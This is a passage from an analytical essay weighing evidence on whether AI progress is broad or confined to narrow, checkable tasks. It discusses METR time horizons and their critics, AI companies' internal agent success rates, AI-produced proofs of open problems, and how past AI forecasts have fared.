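The horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's contractors were consistently slower or faster than typical professionals by the usual spread between people, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times from successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail.

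We would expect this pattern from the arithmetic. If every recorded human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would change only if the errors were proportionally larger for longer tasks. Suppose a model's horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 16 in 16 months, or four doublings. If the long tasks would take a typical professional only a quarter of the recorded time, the horizon has reached only 4 hours, and the doubling time is eight months instead of four.

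ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the true doubling time would be shorter than reported. Errors in the other direction are also possible, as METR's critics have argued.

The method of calculation also matters more as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and its horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models but changed less for older ones. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four different growth curves fit the data about equally well. So it is safer to conclude that horizons have been doubling every few months than that the doubling is getting faster.

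### The objection that the tasks are too tidy

Nathan Witkin makes a more fundamental criticism in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that it is hard to draw any meaningful conclusion from METR's results because the tasks are artificial and the human times are unreliable. In these tasks, unlike in most company work, a program can score every result, nobody else competes or cooperates with the agent, a single mistake is rarely disastrous, and little changes unless the agent changes it.

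METR rated its longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. In the original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The messier tasks may also have been longer, which would itself lower the success rate, but Kwa and colleagues controlled for length and still found that models did worse on messy tasks.

They also found that models were improving at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. This is good evidence against the claim that progress was confined to tidy problems, but it covers only models up to early 2025, and a program could score even the messier tasks.

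Witkin's second complaint is about the people METR timed. METR had roughly three successful attempts per task, by people it recruited largely through its professional network and paid by the hour. Only the fastest received a bonus for speed. When METR tried some tasks from its own codebase, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If the same ratio applied to a 40-hour task, someone who already knew the project could finish it in about two to eight hours. METR accepts part of this point and likens its estimates to the time a new employee or freelancer would need, so a "week of work" is best understood as a week for a skilled outsider.

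Witkin also reports that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. If those tasks were spread evenly across lengths, a model that had memorised all their solutions would need to solve only about a quarter of the other tasks to reach a 50% success rate. Memorising all of them is an extreme case, and the contamination experiments described earlier suggest that seeing a solution does not always help. But leaks could have lengthened some time horizons considerably.

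Developers could also prepare models for the test without seeing any solutions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were 1 to 4 hours long, the range in which the leading models' horizons fell in 2025, and that the topics of these tasks were public. A company that trained its models on similar cybersecurity or machine-learning exercises might unintentionally lengthen their horizons.

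METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on benchmarks beyond METR's own tasks, including GPQA, mathematics contests, programming contests and video questions. In software and text-based reasoning, horizons ranged from 50 minutes to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Horizons for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

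If horizons double every four months, a task type with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter is only 21 to 27 months behind. A model can therefore be much worse at one kind of task than another even though the same progress reaches both, about two years apart. But similar growth rates do not show that a common ability caused them. Witkin replied in a comment at Transformer, which published the essay, that the other benchmarks share many of METR's flaws and that developers train hard for all of them. On that account, the trends look alike because developers are working on everything at once, as in Burnham's contingent world.

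### Tasks that need judgement

Even METR's messier tasks had a result that a program could check. METR has found that agents do much worse when people assess their work as a whole than when automatic tests decide whether it passes. Some work has no useful automatic test. Choosing a research direction is an example, because success may take years to confirm and experts often disagree about it beforehand.

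METR's November 2026 update included two tasks without a checkable answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. OpenAI has described a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work OpenAI employees assign to models.

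The results for designing evaluations also suggest some progress. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, or with Faisal's account, in which no model cleared the bar. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being something METR would want to run. On any of these accounts, the models were poor at the task and had recently been worse. A few researchers' ratings on such a coarse scale cannot show how fast the models were improving, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

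### Todd's case for a short lag

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people misread such results by confusing worse performance with slow improvement. Todd says models are a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, but are improving at almost everything anyone has measured. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

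The main example is LMCA, the non-profit Redwood Research's benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models both score how good each argument is, and the researchers compare the scores. Models have improved steadily for three years, and Todd calculates that they will match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. The test can't show whether models judge arguments better than the experts, because a model that saw a flaw they had missed would be marked wrong.

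Todd's graph may be based on the same philosophy test that METR used. In both tests, models score philosophical arguments and researchers compare the results with human performance, but Newsroom America does not name METR's test, so the match is unconfirmed. If the test is the same, METR's result and Todd's graph are a single piece of evidence. They would also be compatible, since models that reach the experts' level in 2028 should still fall short of it in 2026.

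Todd cites TastEval, a benchmark for research taste, which is skill at choosing problems and designing experiments. A model designs experiments to find out how to achieve a goal, such as fine-tuning another model for a particular task. Better designs reach the same performance with less computing power. Scores began rising faster around the start of 2026.

TastEval requires judgement about which experiments to run, but a computer can measure how well they worked, so developers could train for it much as they do for coding. Rapid gains on TastEval are therefore weaker evidence about work without a checkable answer than gains on LMCA, where the only standard is the experts' opinion.

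Todd draws broader evidence from professional and creative work. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Ratings of AI creative writing have also climbed, and in a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-written passages to those of well-known authors more than half the time. The legal scores are low but rising quickly, which is Todd's point. The quiz is weaker evidence, because readers' preference for a short passage doesn't show that a model could plan and finish a good novel.

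### How far behind, and catching up how fast?

METR found that models are currently poor at certain kinds of judgement, while Todd argues that they will not stay poor for long. These claims mostly concern different questions, since even a large gap today could close quickly.

Suppose the length of checkable tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, and hard-to-check tasks follow the same path two years later. Two years contain almost seven doublings, so the gap is about a hundredfold. A model that could finish 40 hours of checkable work would manage only about 24 minutes of comparable hard-to-check work. Testers would be right to call it far behind on that work, but later models would reach 40 hours there within two years.

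This holds only if models improve equally fast on both kinds of task. If horizons on hard-to-check tasks doubled every seven months instead, they would grow about threefold a year while horizons on checkable tasks grew tenfold, so the ratio between the two would roughly triple every year. Someone who looked only at the hard-to-check tasks would see rapid progress and might not realise that progress on checkable tasks was pulling further ahead.

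The evidence does not yet show which is happening. Todd's philosophy benchmark has the longest record, but a steady rise in its scores can't be converted directly into hours. METR's evaluation-design test allows only a rough comparison with the year before. Epoch AI found that progress had recently accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on hard-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. If it has not, the delay will grow beyond Todd's figure of a couple of years.

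A short delay would also not prove that progress is general, because Todd gives two reasons to expect a short delay. The first is that progress carries over from tasks that are easy to check to tasks that are not. The second is that checking is a matter of degree, so developers can also use their usual training methods on judgement tasks, but more slowly. For example, a company could pay lawyers to grade thousands of contracts and train a model on the grades. The model would get better at contracts, but this would be another separate fix of the kind sceptics describe. Philosophy may be a better place than law to look for carry-over, since companies have less commercial reason to pay for philosophy training.

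## Results on real work and unsolved problems

Almost every task described so far, including METR's, was chosen or written to test AI. Ordinary work is harder to prepare for, because the people who assign it just want it done. In 2026, AI companies began publishing how often agents succeed at tasks their own staff give them. AI systems also solved famous open problems in mathematics, which had no answer key.

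### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI measures how often coding agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them in their daily work. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes the method. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long a person would probably need, had an AI agent judge the outcomes, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving these out probably favours work that is easy to check, such as getting a training run to finish, over work such as suggesting a line of research, which may take months to evaluate.

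OpenAI used an updated method for its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

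Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but at only 25% of requests to write inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The other 75% includes any tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is too harsh in counting all of it as failure.

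In the September analysis, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described those hours as the time the agents took. If half of the successes still needed help in October, a 35% success rate without help would mean an overall rate of 70%.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may not come entirely from better agents. For example, if researchers had delegated only inference code in March, with 25% success, and by October had switched 39% of their requests to monitoring, with 79% success, the average would have risen from 25% to 46% with no change in the agents.

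The real shift was less extreme, but agents' work on monitoring and technical help did grow notably between January and August, according to OpenAI's September data. Researchers were also delegating more high-level tasks, which would lower the success rate, so it is unclear whether the doubling overstates or understates how much the agents improved.

The researchers evidently find the agents useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, though, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2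 Astra. These interviews fit both METR's finding that models are weak at judgement and Todd's view that the weakness is shrinking, but there are too few of them to be more than limited evidence for either.

### Other companies and paid work

Google has published less detail, but its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some components of AI research are becoming automated with people still involved, and that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Agents could still be good at many tasks. If they did half of a team's work instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so the team would at most double its speed.

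According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

AI research is also the work that these companies know best and have the most reason to train their models for. Studies of other paid work cover more occupations, and two prominent ones in 2025 gave very different results. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI collected tasks, such as writing a legal brief or an engineering plan, from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Other professionals compared the models' work with human work without knowing which was which. They judged the best model, Claude Opus 4.1,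 to have done as well as or better than the human in just under half of cases.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including animation, architecture and game design. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result, and the best agent passed on only 2.5% of projects.

Much of the difference comes from the tasks in each study. OpenAI's tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and usually required a document or spreadsheet. Many freelance projects required visual work and several files that had to fit together. Both results are too old to show what current models can do, but they show how much a claim about "real work" depends on which work researchers choose.

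User complaints are even harder to interpret. Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, relays a report that Gemini 4 did worse in practice than its impressive scores suggested. Google disputes this. Without a count of successes and failures, nobody can tell whether the model had a general weakness or a few users had bad luck.

### Naam's factor of 33

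In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that data from inside companies contradict the best-known graphs of AI progress. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, time horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observes internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

The benchmark figures are themselves estimates, which convert a model's ECI score into a METR time horizon. For the most capable models on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about

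$$\frac{26.7 \times 60}{133} \approx 12 \text{ minutes} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{26.7 \times 60}{177} \approx 9 \text{ minutes}$$

The ratios of 33 and 41 are lower because they compare each company's data with the benchmark estimate for its corresponding models rather than for the best models available. If both comparisons use the same internal horizons, the matched benchmark estimates are about 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

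Twelve minutes may seem far too short for agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, but 80% is a demanding standard. METR's S-shaped formula gives a rough check. On this curve, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) fall by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for OpenAI's two bands. In October the log-odds were −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones, a fall of 0.46. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is

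$$\frac{2.8 \text{ hours}}{2^{(1.39+0.16)/0.46}} \approx 16 \text{ minutes}$$

The same steps give the other horizons below.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The sixteen-minute estimate is close to Naam's twelve minutes, but it is based on only two success rates and extrapolates the curve far below the shortest tasks they cover.

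The size of the gap depends heavily on the success rate used. In METR's original data, 50% horizons were about five times as long as 80% horizons. At that ratio, a benchmark estimate of 6.6 hours at 80% corresponds to 33 hours at 50%. That is about 15 times OpenAI's implied horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, so the gap at 50% is less than half the gap at 80%.

The choice also affects how quickly real work seems to be improving. Naam says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmarks. In the table, the implied 80% horizon also grew slowly, by only about 30% from March to October. But the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling about every five months. It would have grown 3.8-fold at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's tasks. The gap between METR's tasks and real work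 therefore widened at both success rates, by about half at 50% and nearly threefold at 80%.

The 80% horizon barely moved because agents improved most, in relative terms, on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length. The 80% figure still matters to anyone who needs a reliable agent, but it is a poor summary of how much the agents improved.

### Objections to the comparison

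Naam addresses three objections in an addendum, one of which is that the ECI may not be the best index. When Epoch AI launched it, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 points, which is more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A flawed index could explain part of the gap but hardly all of it. Using METR's own tasks gives a similar result. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about a working week, as Faisal reported, one-fifth of that is eight hours, close to the 6.6 hours in Naam's comparison.

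Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. If so, the horizon of the best models would be a poor guide to what agents should manage inside OpenAI or Google. This could explain why the ratio for OpenAI rises from 33 to 133 when Naam uses the best models, but it would not explain the 33, which is for matching models. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data on its own work.

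The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do as described, because a file is missing or the idea behind the request is wrong. If 25% of requests of every length are impossible, an agent that completes all the others still succeeds only 75% of the time, so it would not reach 80% even on the shortest tasks.

How much this matters depends on the share of requests that were impossible, which can't be determined from OpenAI's published success rates. If it was 20% in both of OpenAI's bands, October's success rates on feasible tasks would be 57.5% and 44%, and the implied 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 16. The gap that Naam put at a factor of 33 would shrink to a factor of about 12, but it would still be large.

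Differences in how people estimate human time could explain much of the rest. METR's times are closer to those of a skilled outsider, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on tasks from its codebase. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a two-hour task at OpenAI might count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. This alone would cut the factor of 33 to between about 2 and 7. Naam is right that METR's horizons shouldn't be read as the length of job one can hand to an agent at work, but the factor of 33 probably exaggerates how much worse agents are at real tasks.

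### What the gap says about the two readings

A large gap fits either reading. Missing context can shorten an agent's horizon even if its skills aren't narrow, just as a very capable newcomer will struggle with a request when nobody has explained the background.

The gap could also come from training models on tasks that resemble the tests. METR points out that developers can train on any task a program can grade, and do so extensively. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, evaluators would need gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones developers train on, and such tasks are hard to create.

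The change in the gap over time is more informative. Training aimed at test-like tasks would widen the gap, but a constant handicap from missing context would not. The widening since March therefore gives some support to the narrow-puzzle reading, though not strong support, because the change in what researchers delegate could also have caused it.

Unassisted success at OpenAI doubled in seven months, which probably would not have happened if the gains had been confined to benchmarks. At least some of what raised the scores also seems to have helped with work that nobody designed as a test. This does not show general ability, because an AI company can train agents on tasks much like its own and write software to support them. Equally fast growth in unassisted success in an occupation that no developer had prepared for would be much stronger evidence of general ability.

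### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't have already seen the answer to an unsolved problem, so the simplest sceptical explanation of a high benchmark score doesn't apply when it solves one. In November 2026, AI systems solved several open problems that experts had worked on for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses two of them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

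One is VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the famous P ≠ NP problem, open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a two-by-two matrix they are

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} = ad - bc \qquad \text{and} \qquad \operatorname{perm}\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} = ad + bc$$

The determinant and the permanent of a matrix are sums of the same products, but in the determinant some of the products have minus signs. For a 20-by-20 matrix, each sum has about 2.4 billion billion products. A standard method uses the minus signs to simplify the matrix, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent or proved that none exists. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that the number of additions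 and multiplications needed to compute the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size, which rules out such a shortcut. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

The same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of connections that links every point in a network, such as cables connecting a group of towns. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible connections, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had long wanted such a method. Earlier algorithms either relied on random choices to reach that speed or came very close without them. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify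 them.

That month, mathematicians also used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that infinitely many solutions of a certain equation all lie on one line. The positions of these solutions determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected average frequency.

### What the proofs establish about recall

Contamination may have raised some GPQA scores, but it could not have supplied a complete proof of VP ≠ VNP, because nobody had written one. Guessing would not have helped either, since most experts already believed the statement was true and the difficulty was in proving it.

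A weaker form of the objection remains. The models certainly trained on published mathematics, and their proofs may well combine techniques from it, which Mitchell might call approximate retrieval. But mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known techniques. They had the same literature for decades without finding the right combination, so finding it was a large part of the problem. If this counts as retrieval, the term doesn't distinguish models from people.

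The results also cover different areas, from prime numbers to algebra to network algorithms. Developers could not have trained on the solutions, and the skill goes well beyond olympiad problems, which are written to be solvable within hours. It is now hard to defend the view that AI has only solved a series of narrow puzzles within mathematics and theoretical computer science.

### Why mathematics leaves breadth undecided

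Mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks because a program such as Lean can check a whole proof, not just the final answer. That training could produce a broad skill at proving theorems that still does not carry over to work no program can check.

Checking also helps after training is over. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a difficult theorem on each independent attempt. After 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

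$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99\%$$

Because a checker can pick out the correct proof, the 4,999 or so failures waste only computing power. A manager who received 5,000 business plans, one of them excellent, would have no such way to find it. Solving an open problem therefore requires much less reliability than ordinary office work, where an agent usually gets one attempt and someone has to rely on the result. This is one possible reason AI could prove theorems that nobody had been able to prove, while agents completed only a quarter of OpenAI's requests for inference code.

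Successes are also more visible than failures. Outsiders cannot calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems a company tried and how many attempts it made on each. Some failures do become public. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, including machine-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. People could find these mistakes quickly because they were in mathematics, whereas flaws in a legal strategy or hiring plan might go unnoticed for years.

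In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributes much of the recent progress in coding to tools that run code and verify results rather than to larger models. He sees no evidence that Anthropic's Mythos is an important step towards broad superintelligence. His argument seems to apply less to the spanning tree algorithm, because the researchers checked the work themselves and credited the model with the main ideas. It still raises a fair question about how much of the ability would remain where no tool can verify the results.

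Some people in the industry also expect uneven progress. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, predicts "jagged" superintelligence in mathematics, finance and science well before general AI (Sequoia Capital, *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*).

Early success in mathematics fits both readings, because work with checkable answers is the easiest to train for, whether or not the skill transfers to other fields. If mathematical training builds a general ability, models should also improve in fields such as law or management without much specialised training. Otherwise, developers will have to train models for each field separately.

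## How forecasts based on each reading have fared

Nobody can yet check whether training in mathematics will make models good at law or management. But for years people have made predictions about AI for specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to show how well each way of forecasting works.

### One trend line or a list of training targets

People who think progress is general can forecast scores by extending a single trend in ability and estimating how hard each benchmark is. In the worked example with three benchmarks, successive models had abilities of 0, 2 and 4. If the next one reaches 6, it should score 50% on any benchmark of difficulty 6, whether it covers tax law or crosswords.

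On the narrow-puzzle reading, a forecast depends heavily on the benchmark's subject. Developers are more likely to pay to train for a task if a program can check the answers and customers want the skill. Scores on a well-known coding benchmark should therefore rise fast, while scores on Epoch AI's test with the IKEA manual should barely move until someone starts making training tasks for it.

The two methods give much the same forecast for famous benchmarks, because developers work on those. Their forecasts differ for neglected tasks, but forecasting contests rarely include such tasks.

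### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues offered prizes to professional forecasters for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, and the forecasters expected the top score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022. It reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The forecasters had not expected scores above 50% until 2025. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%.

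The contest's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may have made the misses look worse. But Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for a separate forecast without that limit. That forecast implied only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

The size of the MATH error is partly due to luck, because Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. Google had also trained that model, Minerva, on extra scientific papers and mathematical web pages, so narrow progress could explain the jump as easily as general progress.

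The other two benchmarks tested computer vision. Systems improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in short videos, and somewhat slower at classifying small pictures altered to fool them. This uneven progress fits the narrow reading, but it is weak evidence about today's models because vision systems and language models were largely separate at the time.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier contests). *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's review of the first results, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

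| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

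How badly the forecasters did on AI depends on whether the four outcomes were related. If they were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen. But if one ability drives all four scores, misjudging its growth could explain every miss. Four errors in the same direction fit general progress well, but a burst of investment in many separate skills would also produce them.

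Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended current trends. This gives only limited support to forecasting AI progress with a single trend line, since the comparison covered 38 questions on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy. The formula did well partly because many of these questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

Forecasts improved once people had seen how fast scores could rise. In July 2022, Steinhardt made new predictions for June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the expected range.

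### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below are from the time of the survey, before OpenAI announced o3, which soon raised some of them.

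| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

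These forecasts were much more accurate than those from 2021, although the two closest, for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, need some qualification. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and another model might have scored higher. The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than it looks against a starting score of 2%, because o3 had already raised the best score to 24%.

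Faulty tests may explain part of the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. If all 82 tasks in which OpenAI later found serious faults were impossible, even a perfect programmer could not have reached the forecast score of 88%. Epoch doubted that faults had held scores down, because models had between them solved 87% of the tasks. However, some of those solutions may have relied on leaked details.

Some of the forecasters extended recent trends, while others argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise quickly because companies work specifically on that benchmark. Some forecasters were wrong about Cybench because they reasoned from companies' incentives, expecting developers to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny of their models' hacking skills.

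Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They tended to predict faster benchmark progress than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Predicting scores accurately was therefore weak evidence that a person's wider view of AI was right. The AI Digest also opened a survey for 2026, but nobody can score it fully until the year ends.

### Greenblatt's expectations

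In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been somewhat slower than expected. Greenblatt had earlier seen reasonable arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress, perhaps including a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August, though Greenblatt had treated that figure as a serious possibility rather than the most likely outcome. GPT-5's horizon was about 3.5 times shorter.

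Greenblatt then predicted that the horizon would double about every 170 days over the next two years. Greenblatt's probability that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to 15%.

Progress was faster than the revised forecast. With doublings every 170 days, the horizon would have reached about 11 hours by September 2026, or 18 hours if counted from METR's later, higher estimate for GPT-5. By then, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks about a working week (40 hours) long, so the forecast was two to four times too low. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 110 days.

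Greenblatt correctly predicted both times that horizons would keep growing, but misjudged how fast. Small errors in a growth rate compound quickly, so a trend line is a poor guide to dates even when the trend continues. The forecasts were also mostly about software tasks, where we would expect rapid improvement under either reading.

### What the sceptics predicted

Gary Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. One of the high-confidence predictions correctly contradicted Elon Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025.

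The total is hard to compare with the survey results, because none of the 17 predicted a benchmark score and most had no number. Many were also easy to get right. Even a firm believer in general progress would have expected copyright lawsuits to continue and models to make some reasoning errors, so such predictions can come true without favouring either reading.

Marcus's more informative prediction was that agents would attract endless hype but remain far from reliable, "except possibly in very narrow use cases". Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, found that coding agents succeeded but other kinds of work got no equivalent. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Marcus's prediction counts as a success for the narrow reading, since developers had trained heavily for coding.

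One of the low-confidence predictions in Marcus's *Review of past predictions* is an even clearer test. Marcus suggested that new models might be good at tasks for which developers could create high-quality synthetic data, but only slightly better than GPT-4 at other tasks. The rapid gains in mathematics and programming fit the first half of this prediction. The second half is harder to score because the two 2025 studies of paid work described earlier had very different results, and Marcus gave no figure for what would count as slight.

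Marcus admits some mistakes in the same review. He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding, but it did so at a valuation above $150 billion. He also judged that the leading models of 2024 had stayed at about GPT-4's level, except possibly o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released. But on GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 23 points higher than GPT-4o, released earlier that year.

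Marcus predicted that 2026 would bring no artificial general intelligence and few useful household robots, but he again did not forecast test scores. The year's perfect olympiad results and proofs of open problems therefore do not contradict his predictions, although few sceptics had forecast either.

### Forecasts of real-world effects

A correct forecast of a benchmark score does not show what the score measures. Someone who knew that developers were buying thousands of practice tasks in office software could have predicted the rise in OSWorld scores without expecting models to improve at anything else. Forecasts of effects outside the tests are more informative, because those effects depend on whether the models' skills are useful.

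The respondents who forecast benchmark scores well in the 2025 survey had mixed results on revenue and risk ratings. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion; the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did.

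On the other hand, they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Revenue is the better measure of how useful models are, since customers have to find them worth paying for. But it doesn't show how broadly useful they are, because a company could earn a great deal from a model that was excellent at programming and mediocre at everything else.

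In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, made forecasts for five areas of work, which allows a comparison between them. Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each area, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores the forecasts as of mid-August.

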